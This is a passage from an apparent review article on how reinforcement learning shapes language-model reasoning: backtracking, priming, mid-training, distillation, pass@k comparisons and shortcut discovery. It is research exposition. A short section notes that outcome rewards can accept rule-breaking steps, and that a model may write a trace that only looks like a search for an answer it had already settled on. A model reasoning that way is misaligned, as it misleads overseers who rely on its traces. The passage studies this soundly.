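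R1 is a poor test of what reinforcement learning produces, because DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained a small base model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown, with rewards only for accuracy and format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58% in 250 steps. Questions followed by answers became more common throughout training, as did conflicts between viewpoints, although neither was rewarded directly. By step 120 the traces contained remarks such as "Again no luck" and proposals to try negative numbers. Shifts of viewpoint increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them, which is what one would expect if the reward reinforces changing course only while it helps.

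To test whether the conversational features cause better answers, the researchers altered the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1's outputs. They found a pattern of activity that tends to accompany expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also checked its results about six more times per trace and backtracked more. Strengthening other conversational patterns, chosen at random, helped much less. The improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to reconsider, and the conversational tone may only reflect how people write when they reconsider.

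Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the conversational form helps. The researchers fine-tuned small models on reasoning about the same problems, written either as dialogues between several characters or as monologues, and then gave both groups the same reinforcement learning. A Llama model that began with dialogues reached 40% on Countdown after 150 steps, compared with about 18% for one that began with monologues. For Qwen, the dialogues mainly sped up learning, and even the model that wasn't fine-tuned first eventually caught up. The dialogues may also have contained more disagreement and more alternatives than the monologues, so the experiment does not separate the effect of form from that of content.

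### How a trace differs from a person's record

A developer who writes up an afternoon's work chooses what to mention and writes for a reader. A model's trace, by contrast, is part of the work, because each token becomes input for the next. During R1-Zero's training, only a scoring program processed the traces, which mixed languages and were hard to follow. When DeepSeek tested an extra reward for keeping to one language on a smaller model, the traces became more readable, but performance on a coding test fell slightly.

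R1-Zero's traces also contain less feedback from outside the model. On a mathematics problem, nothing responds to the model during an attempt, so it can find a mistake only by rereading or recalculating, whereas the developer could use test results and the program's output. A trace includes such evidence only if the environment lets the model run commands and see the results.

Finally, a trace may not show everything the model computed, because each token results from a large internal calculation and only the token appears in the text. An outcome reward does not check whether the written steps led to the answer. For example, Abdulsalam and colleagues used a reward that accepted rule-breaking steps as long as the format and the final symbol were right. Models can also solve some problems without writing any steps, so a model could settle on an answer early and still write what looks like a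 search for it. One way to test for this is to change a step in the trace, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

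## What must the starting model already know for this to work?

An outcome reward can make backtracking more common only if some successful attempts already contain it. Suppose a model backtracks its way to a correct answer in a share q of its attempts, and developers train it on N groups of G attempts each. The expected number of groups with at least one such success is

N × (1 − (1 − q)^G)

In 10,000 groups of eight attempts, a model that shows the behavior once in a thousand attempts will produce about 80 groups that contain it. If the model shows it once in a million attempts, the expected number is 0.08, so training will probably never have an example to reinforce.

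*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that in a small artificial setting, a count of this kind determined whether reinforcement learning added a new behaviour (switching to another action after a failure). One formula fitted to thirteen training recipes predicted results for similar recipes but not for lower learning rates or other model sizes, so it can't yet forecast how a commercial model would respond.

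### Two models, one training recipe

Gandhi and colleagues showed how much the starting model matters by training two base models of about three billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores. They trained for 250 steps with PPO, making four attempts per problem and receiving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the required format. Around step 30, Qwen began to write much longer answers and its accuracy climbed. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

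Before any of this training, Qwen already backtracked and verified its results much more often than the small Llama. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times as large, showed these habits more often than the small Llama, but it still seldom backtracked and did not close the gap with Qwen.

Two models from different companies differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed Llama's habits directly, which they called priming. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown problems using only specified behaviours, such as backtracking without verification, then fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the resulting traces and repeated the reinforcement learning. They also tried several control versions.

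| What Llama learned from first | Countdown result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens as long as the real traces | About 30–35% |
| Traces with backtracking and other behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Traces with the same behaviours but only wrong answers | Same as with correct traces |
| Mathematical web text rewritten to show the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
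| Mathematical web text rewritten without them | Limited improvement |

The placeholder result rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that priming only made Llama write more before answering. The wrong-answer result suggests that the habit of searching mattered more than having correct solutions to copy.

When the traces contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened setting subgoals and working backwards. Qwen eventually stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried one combination after another. This fits the rule that a reward reinforces a step only while the step is more common in successes than in failures.

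The experiment with web text bears most directly on what the web lacks. The researchers picked out OpenWebMath pages that showed the four behaviours and pages that hardly did, and made a training set of 8.3 million tokens from each. Each set was less than a thousandth of OpenWebMath, yet the first was enough for Llama to match Qwen. However, the researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite every page as a question, a first-person thought and an answer, and for the first set they told it to include the behaviours. Some of the backtracking that Llama learned from therefore probably came from Qwen-2.5-32B rather than the people who wrote the pages.

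### Where a base model's second thoughts come from

Before reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, could already produce something like R1-Zero's "aha moment." When Liu and colleagues asked it a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the base models they tested showed some self-reflection.

One possible explanation is that these models were trained on the output of earlier models. Liu and colleagues suspect something like this of Qwen2.5, whose pretraining text may have included questions joined to their answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, compared with 23.8% when the prompt also contained four worked examples. Most base models need some such prompt to answer a question at all. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered bare questions least often,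 which suggests that its pretraining text contained few questions joined to answers. It can't have learned to reconsider its answers from R1-Zero, because DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from it, and the awkward silence reads more like a person joking on a forum than like a reasoning model. Still, its web text may have contained answers written by older chat models.

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often the word "wait" appeared in the output of published versions of models from different stages of training. After general pretraining, OLMo-3 wrote it about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training on a mix that included reasoning traces, the rate was 4.03, about a hundred times higher. Two other base models whose pretraining text included reasoning data, MiMo-7B and SmolLM3-3B, also wrote it more than four times per 1,000 tokens. The timing doesn't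 identify the documents responsible, but for these models, the most likely source is reasoning traces from earlier models.

Reinforcement learning rarely introduced the word "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 training runs whose base models almost never wrote it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH test, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for example, reached 91.4% while writing "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens, and openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not replace it.

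A model can reconsider without saying "wait". Kou and colleagues list *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Shah, Rushton and colleagues, 2025) among the papers that found reflection in base models. That paper used versions of OLMo-2 saved during pretraining, and OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter base model seldom writes "wait".

Where the habit already existed, reinforcement learning could make it more accurate. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with a planted arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the errors and 19.9% of the correct passages. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model raised more false alarms, but the difference between the two rates grew from 27 to 48 percentage points.

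The reward can also remove a habit. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen mathematics model on 512 traces full of "Wait", it wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word had disappeared, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Raising the limit on answer length did not prevent the loss. Llama kept backtracking under the same kind of pressure in Countdown, probably because Countdown requires search, whereas a model that knows enough mathematics can solve many MATH problems without backtracking.

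Kou and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about all such counts. They used two language models to judge how often OLMo-3 revised its work, and compared the judgements with labels from human experts on 60 sentences. Revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% during reinforcement learning according to the experts, but fell from 26.0% to 12.9% according to one of the two models. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to count behaviours, so their scores on Countdown are firmer evidence than their counts of how often each model backtracked.

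### Why one recipe worked on Qwen and failed on Llama

The difference between the two families also appears outside Countdown. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train base models of the same families and sizes on mathematics problems. Qwen's correct answers grew steadily longer, and its scores rose on every test. Llama began to state a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it hit the 4,096-token limit. It gained little on most tests and got worse at school mathematics.

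To find out what Llama lacked, the researchers gave versions of it different kinds of mid-training, each with 20 billion tokens, before the same reinforcement learning. The choice of web pages mattered a great deal. Mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of mathematical pages, led to large gains after reinforcement learning, while FineMath-4plus led to small gains and the model still collapsed into repetition.

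They then replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked answers. Short solutions helped only once the mix also contained 1% ordinary instructions and replies. Long reasoning traces, which may include reflection and backtracking, led to much better results but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and jumps in length. The researchers stabilized training by changing the prompt and raising the length limit from 2,048 tokens to 4,096 and then 8,192.

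For the final version, they trained Llama on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion more in three variants, which used long traces, short solutions or a mixture. After reinforcement learning, the long-trace variant matched Qwen2.5-3B and the other two came slightly behind. Before reinforcement learning, the long-trace variant had scored lower on MATH-500 than the short-solution one, at 25.8% against 31.4%. An ordinary test of a base model may therefore fail to measure how suitable it is for reinforcement learning.

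Llama's recovery depended on earlier reasoning models. Long reasoning traces made up 30% of the text in the best variant's last training stage, and half of those came from a collection distilled from DeepSeek models. Wang and colleagues list doing without such traces as future work.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes that mid-training supplies missing basic skills, and reinforcement learning then combines and strengthens them. This fits the Llama results. It also means that a gain after reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the text used in mid-training just before it.

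### Can a model write its own preparation?

Borrowed traces would matter less if a model could produce its own. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. The model tried to solve each of 7,112 school mathematics questions in up to 64 ways, based on advice from George Pólya's *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting a problem into simpler ones. It wrote 128 candidate solutions for each question and approach. A program discarded the wrong ones, and a second trained model chose the one that best followed the approach.

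The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these solutions and then applied GRPO. On six sets of harder problems, average pass@64 was 44.2% with reinforcement learning alone and 48.1% when the model had first learned 16 approaches per question. The variety of approaches mattered more than the number of questions. With 7,408 examples in each case, training on 16 solutions to each of 463 questions gave better results than training on one solution to each of 7,408 questions.

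RRV and colleagues explain the benefit with a calculation about a single training update. If a model gives one next token a probability of 1 − ε, an update with learning rate η and advantage A changes that probability by about ηAε². If the model instead divides its probability evenly among N tokens, the change is about

ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

A model that assigns 99% probability to one option has ε = 0.01, so the change is 0.0001 × ηA. For a model that assigns 50% to each of two options, the change is 0.25 × ηA, or 2,500 times as large.

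In the clock-change example, a model that is 99% sure it should edit the "less than" will hardly learn from one failed attempt. A model that is equally inclined to edit it or to print the start and end of the day will shift noticeably towards printing. The calculation treats each token separately, unlike real training, but it shows why a model should know several approaches before reinforcement learning begins.

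Reinforcement learning also led Llama to combine approaches more often. After mid-training on 16 of the approaches, 23.3% of its traces on the 2024 AIME used more than one. With reinforcement learning, the share rose to 56.7%, although none of the examples had been written to combine approaches. A language model labelled the traces, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### When wrong answers help and when they hurt

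RRV and colleagues also tested whether the approaches would help if every example ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, models mid-trained on those examples scored lower on all six sets of problems than a model that had skipped mid-training. That seems to contradict the Countdown experiment, in which wrong traces prepared Llama as well as correct ones.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, ran a similar test on eight kinds of puzzle. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on either correct or incorrect attempts by a version of the same model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. After another round of reinforcement learning, the incorrect attempts had changed accuracy in the same direction as the correct ones on all but one of the puzzles that allowed a comparison. But pairing each question with the trace for a different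 question ruined training. The model's reward soon stopped rising, even though the traces still contained well-formed searches.

A trace therefore has to make sense as a response to its question, even if it fails. Gandhi and colleagues saw their result as extending work by Dacheng Li and others (2025). That paper's title says that "structure, not content, is what matters", but the mathematics result shows that this is too general.

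The most likely explanation is that a wrong answer means different things in the two kinds of task. In a failed Countdown search, every calculation may be correct and every rejected path may really be a dead end, so a model that copies the trace learns sound habits even though the player hasn't found the solution yet. In a school mathematics problem, a wrong answer usually means that the writer made a mistake without noticing, so a model that copies the solution learns to make the mistake and carry on.

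The models also differed in what they already knew. The base version of Llama lacked the habit of backtracking, so it could learn something new even from failed searches. The instruction-trained version already knew how to set out a solution and had less to gain from bad examples. The puzzle experiments tested models on the kind of puzzle they had practised, where rewards could correct errors from the traces, while RRV and colleagues tested theirs on much harder problems than those in the mid-training data. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

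### How much backtracking to teach

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of wrong turns in the examples. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a search program to produce a correct solution, then inserted a chosen number of detours, each followed by a return to the last good position. They did the same for Arc-1D, a puzzle in which the player infers a rule from pairs of number rows and applies it to a new row. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after fine-tuning on these traces, followed by reinforcement learning.

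| Detours per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 38.9% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 86.9% | 69.7% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 86.1% | 60.8% | not tested |
| 3 | 84.8% | 32.4% | not tested |
| 5 | not tested | not tested | 28.9% |
| 10 | not tested | not tested | 0.0% |

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen and a small Llama also did best with no detours on Arc-1D and one on Countdown. On Sudoku, the larger Qwen did best with five detours and Llama with ten, though Llama scored less than two points higher with ten than with five. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems call for more backtracking.

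The pattern for Arc-1D and Countdown is convincing because it holds for all three models. On a puzzle that needs no search, examples with detours mostly teach mistakes. The Sudoku results are less reliable because the smaller Qwen scored zero with one detour and with ten, which looks more like failed training than a smooth effect of difficulty. Three puzzles are also too few to establish a general rule.

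Reinforcement learning alone failed on Sudoku because Qwen solved none of the boards before training. Its reward stayed at 0.1, which it earned for formatting, and the researchers couldn't fine-tune it on its own correct attempts because there weren't any. It needed solutions from the search program to get started. A search program can write out a puzzle solution with a chosen number of wrong guesses, but no program can do the same for an afternoon of programming.

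### Treating attempts as more text

Developers can start reinforcement learning before they finish the mid-training meant to prepare a model for it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a model's successful attempts as one more kind of text to imitate, alongside web pages and worked examples. Each success gets a weight of one divided by the share of attempts that succeeded, so successes on harder problems count more. If two of eight attempts at the clock-change bug pass the tests, each of the two counts four times and the failures don't count.

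The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of solved logic puzzles. In the usual order, the puzzles came after the general text and before reinforcement learning. In the mixed version, they appeared towards the end of pretraining and again during reinforcement learning.

After reinforcement learning, the best mixed versions were more accurate than the model trained in the usual order, including on puzzles larger than any in training, and they forgot less of what they had learned from general text. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained in the usual order had been ahead on the standard puzzles. Wang and colleagues found the same misleading signal in Llama.

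The benefits were less clear with a larger model and a realistic mix of web text, mathematics and code. Mixing reduced forgetting and left mathematics accuracy about the same, but coding accuracy fell as the share of mid-training text grew. Even this larger model, at 0.76 billion parameters, was tiny by commercial standards.

### Traces as a corpus for other models

Once one model has learned to search, other models can learn from its reasoning traces. This is called distillation, and it is the most literal way reinforcement learning could supply the record of trial and error that web text lacks. Kou and colleagues looked at 14 models that were trained on reasoning traces and whose base models did not use "wait". Thirteen began using the word. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so models seem to pick up the phrases in the traces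 they learn from.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B both began as Qwen2.5-32B. The first was trained on R1's outputs, and the second was trained only with reinforcement learning. In tests by Kou and colleagues, they scored 89.5% and 91.4% respectively on MATH-500, so reinforcement learning alone did as well as distillation. But both scores are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference. On the harder 2024 AIME, DeepSeek had found that its distilled model scored 72.6%, while a model of the same size that it trained directly with reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. A smaller model may rarely find a successful approach to such problems by itself, whereas R1's traces contain many.

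But traces from a stronger model aren't always the best preparation. RRV and colleagues compared training a Llama model on its own solutions with training it on 16 traces per question from QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on its own solutions had higher pass@64 and equal or better single-try accuracy. The QwQ traces were less varied, and the model trained on them became wordy and repetitive. Both sets covered only school mathematics questions. The small model could already solve these often enough to provide good examples of its own, which it could not have done for Sudoku.

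Like the kart-racing recordings, distilled traces may not cover the mistakes the new model makes. Reinforcement learning after distillation can fill this gap.

At least in mathematics, the training text for base models now includes some of the trial and error that web text lacks, and models wrote much of it. All four Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested wrote "wait" about one to two times per 1,000 tokens before any further training, while Qwen2.5 base models almost never did. Developers who start from a recent base model may therefore be starting from one that has already been trained on earlier models' recorded attempts.

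## Does the training create new methods or make existing ones more likely?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what appears in a model's own attempts, and much of that comes from the base model. Some researchers argue that the training only makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, while others argue that it can build methods the base model did not have. If the first group is right, the trial and error in the traces is a selection from what the base model had already learned, and the training adds little to the record of trial and error that web text lacks. Most of the evidence comes from giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems and comparing which problems each one ever solves.

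### Counting successes over many attempts

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count c successes and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 64 attempts, pass@8 is 1 − (56 × 55)/(64 × 63) = 23.6%. Putting the observed rate of 2/64 into the simpler formula gives 22.4%, and on average that shortcut underestimates the true value.

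Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But the base model does better when each problem gets 14 or more attempts. With 100 attempts per problem, it scores 99.4% and the trained model scores 50%.

If training only makes existing solutions more likely, the base model should catch up with the trained model when both get enough attempts at each problem. The trained model should stay ahead on problems that need a new method if training has added one. However, pass@k only measures whether a model solves a problem within k attempts, so it can't detect a new method for a problem that the base model already solves in another way.

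### Base models that overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison for Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

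The gap also widened during training. In one run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six training algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Each left single-try accuracy more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the training had made only some of the base model's occasional successes reliable. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model at every k, as one would expect if DeepSeek-R1's traces had taught it new methods.

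Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model would write the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, which for a text of T tokens is

exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens))

Perplexity is low when a model can easily predict a text. The base model's perplexity on the trained model's answers was as low as on its own most typical answers. However, this comparison covered only two problems, and perplexity averages over a whole answer, so it can hide a rare but decisive step. For example, if one token in a thousand has a probability of 1/1,000, it raises the perplexity by only about 0.7%.

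### Can a model learn what it never samples?

These training methods are on-policy, which means the model learns only from attempts by its current version. This suggests that training can't teach a model a method it never samples.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so it is too strong to say that a model could never have produced a given solution before reinforcement learning. Training can take a solution too unlikely to be seen in practice and raise its probability until it appears regularly. A test score of zero is also limited evidence, because after 1,024 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is still about 0.3%.

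The argument also leaves out the fact that the model changes during training. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes once in a thousand attempts. If they are independent, it takes both once in a million. But if some easier problems need only the first step and others only the second, training on them can make both steps common, and the full solution will then start to appear.

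*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked 3,795 problems on which a model had failed all of its first eight attempts. During training, the model solved about 65% of them at least once. The base model could probably already solve some of these occasionally, since a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row. Still, the result shows that a model can fail all its early attempts at a problem and solve it later in training.

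Training can also make a model lose solutions it could produce before. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training tended to improve performance on problems where the base model already gave correct solutions a high probability. Where correct solutions were unlikely, training tended to make them even less likely and to reinforce the answers the model already gave most often, even wrong ones.

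*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) traces the loss to the start of a solution. It compared the probabilities that a model gave to 1,530 valid arithmetic solutions early and late in training, and the largest drop was at the first number. The model had become less likely to begin an alternative route but could still carry out the later arithmetic. If the same happens in programming, a trained model might rarely print the start and end of the day itself, but still be able to use the output if someone else printed them.

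### Does longer training change the result?

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that most training runs were too short. In a 2025 project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. They modified GRPO to keep the model's attempts varied, for example by replacing groups that gave no signal and periodically updating the reference copy. They concluded that long training could enable a model to solve problems that the starting model had failed despite extensive sampling.

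Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, then tested ProRL's models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but it failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Even identical models would differ on some questions by chance, because a question solved once in thousands of attempts may go unsolved in the next batch. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so most of this imbalance is probably not due to chance.

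Only nine of the 48 new questions were in mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, including Arc-1D, the first version kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. ProRL therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves, but the gains were small and came with larger losses. The starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it could already use many of the methods that reinforcement learning might otherwise have to discover.

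Longer training can cause losses. Wu and colleagues trained another distilled model and tested it on a set of olympiad problems during training. After 30 steps, it had gained 13 problems and lost 22. After 300 steps, it had gained only 5 and lost 61.

### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

Another objection is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model that can rule out most of those numbers needs fewer guesses.

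*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. It used a language model to check solutions by Qwen2.5-32B and a trained version of it on five mathematics tests. The base model often reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which had inflated its pass@k. The trained model scored well even when a solution had to pass every one of several checks.

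Yue and colleagues had considered the problem of lucky guesses and checked some solutions by hand. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 school mathematics questions that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and to five of the six hard AIME problems that the researchers could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where a random guess is very unlikely to pass the tests. Lucky guesses inflate base models' scores in mathematics, perhaps by a lot on the hardest problems, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

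### One success in a thousand

Even if a base model can find every solution eventually, a user may not be able to benefit. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and the user then has to identify a correct one. A program could run the tests on all 693 proposed fixes for the clock-change bug, but a lawyer would have to read the drafts of a legal brief.

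The difference grows when a task has several parts. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, where the player colours points so that no two connected points match, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL's model solved 96% of cases in one attempt and its starting model solved 12%. Both solved every case with 2,048 attempts, so pass@k at that budget shows no new ability. But if a longer task required solving ten such puzzles in a row, with no check until the end, the trained model would finish it 66% of the time and the starting model about once in 1.6 billion attempts. Training can therefore put longer tasks within reach by making existing skills reliable, even if it adds no new ones.

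### Shortcuts in an invented grammar

With commercial models, nobody outside the company knows everything in the pretraining text, so a method that looks new may already have been in it. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment with strings of symbols. They generated all the pretraining text themselves and could check every step the model wrote.

Their grammar has 20 letters, and each can expand into one or more longer strings. In one example, *a* expands to *qs*, *q* to *nd* and *s* to *iq*. Given *ndiq* and the target *a*, the model can contract *nd* to *q* to get *qiq*, then *iq* to *s* to get *qs*, and finally *qs* to *a*. The pretraining text contained long random chains of expansions and contractions, each step applying one rule. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reaching the target in the right format.

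The model had only 256 tokens per answer. At difficulty level 1, a solution that applied one rule at a time fitted within the limit. Such a solution was one step too long at level 2, two at level 3, and so on, so the model had to save steps to fit. The researchers trained it on levels 1 to 3 and tested it on levels 1 to 5.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 62.5% of the level 1 problems, 18.75% at level 2 and 6.25% at level 3. It solved none of the 32 problems at levels 4 and 5. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at these two levels within 16 attempts.

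The model found shortcuts by combining rules. If *ae* contracts to *c* and *bc* contracts to *a*, the model could rewrite *bae* as *a* in one step. It also learned to apply two independent rules at once, such as rewriting *ndiq* directly as *qs*. Neither kind of shortcut appeared as a step in the pretraining text. At first, training mainly strengthened the single rules. Combined rules became more common from about iteration 5,000 and overtook the single rules by about iteration 12,500. By the end, most uses of combined rules repeated ones the model had found earlier, so it had built up a stock of methods.

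The model could also have earned the reward with invalid shortcuts. A version trained by rejection fine-tuning wrote many of these, but they stayed rare under GRPO.

The pretraining text still mattered. When the researchers made contractions less common in it, the model never reliably developed shortcuts. It also failed when they restored the share of contractions but left them scattered among expansions instead of in runs. The text had to include several simplifying steps in a row before reinforcement learning could compress them. This suggests that a base model may learn more from a connected record of work than from the same steps scattered across many pages.

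The experiment shows that an outcome reward can produce methods absent from the pretraining text. It is less clear that the trained model solved problems the base model could not, because a token limit kept the base model from using its usual method. With more tokens, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems one rule at a time.

### The same test with Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, a model with ordinary pretraining, on simplifying logical circuits. If ⊕ means "exactly one of the two is true", then B ⊕ B is always false, and A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) simplifies to A. They replaced the names of the operations with meaningless tokens so that the model could not just recall textbook identities. They then taught it the tokens' meanings through supervised fine-tuning on examples that removed one operation at a time. Again, a limit on length made this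 step-by-step method too slow for harder circuits.

The fine-tuned model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted within the limit but rarely solved longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with only 16 attempts. Each of these solutions had at least one valid step that combined several simplifications.

The model had learned general operations, since the combined steps worked with variable names it had not seen together before. It also applied a rule that training had never required, X ∨ (Y ⊕ Y) → X, where ∨ means "or", to seven of the nine circuits where it was useful. This rule closely resembles those it had practised. The model never used a less similar rule, (X ∧ Y) ∨ X → X, where ∧ means "and", although 11 circuits allowed it. This test is less strict than the grammar test because the model may have recognised familiar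 logic behind the meaningless tokens, but it shows that the effect can occur in an ordinary language model.

### What changes inside a mathematics model

Other evidence supports the view that training mostly brings out existing abilities. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret, to track changes in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during GRPO training. Only about ten patterns changed substantially. Those that grew stronger were active mainly at arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the marks around mathematical formulas.

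The researchers then strengthened these patterns directly in the base model, without training it. Its score under the training reward, which required both a correct answer and the right format, rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% after reinforcement learning. When correct answers in any format counted, the base model scored 27.5% and the trained model 30.8%. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from putting answers in a format the scoring program accepted.

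In a separate test, Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that another small Qwen model had answered wrongly before reinforcement learning and correctly afterwards. They let the original model try each problem 64 times, and it solved all 29 at least once. It was right in 23.5% of attempts on average, so it could already solve these problems before the training, though not reliably.

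Longer training brought a larger improvement. After 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy regardless of format was 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the base model. The researchers interpret this as a modest gain in reasoning. Part of the difference may be due to chance if this test was similar in size to the steering experiment, where the confidence interval for the base model ran from about 20% to 36%.

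A comparison with prompting suggests that a prompt can replace the training on easy problems but not on harder ones. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on school mathematics from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost as high as the 76.0% it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500 problems, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 61.4%.

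### Helping with problems that have no successes

When all attempts at a problem fail, developers can bring in outside help. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem. They chose ten problems that it solved only after many attempts and ten that it failed to solve. A teacher model wrote solutions that included reflection and alternative approaches. The researchers fine-tuned the original model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on a larger set of problems. They repeated the cycle three times with each of five models.

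Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points, in line with the results of Yue and colleagues, while the curriculum raised it by 9.8 points. Across the five models, the base model failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but the number of unsolved cases fell only to 350 because the trained models no longer solved 38 problems that the base models had solved.

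The gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing methods. Some of the starting scores also look too low. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on a single try, far below DeepSeek's published result. A limit on answer length or a problem with reading the answers may have hidden successes, so part of the improvement could come from shorter or better formatted answers. The study is still good evidence that a small number of outside examples can give reinforcement learning a usable signal where the model's own attempts provide none.

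### Agents that need information from their environment

In all of these experiments, a model writes an answer without outside information. But an agent can act, observe the result and then decide what to do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that this changes the question, because more attempts can't always replace more steps within an attempt.

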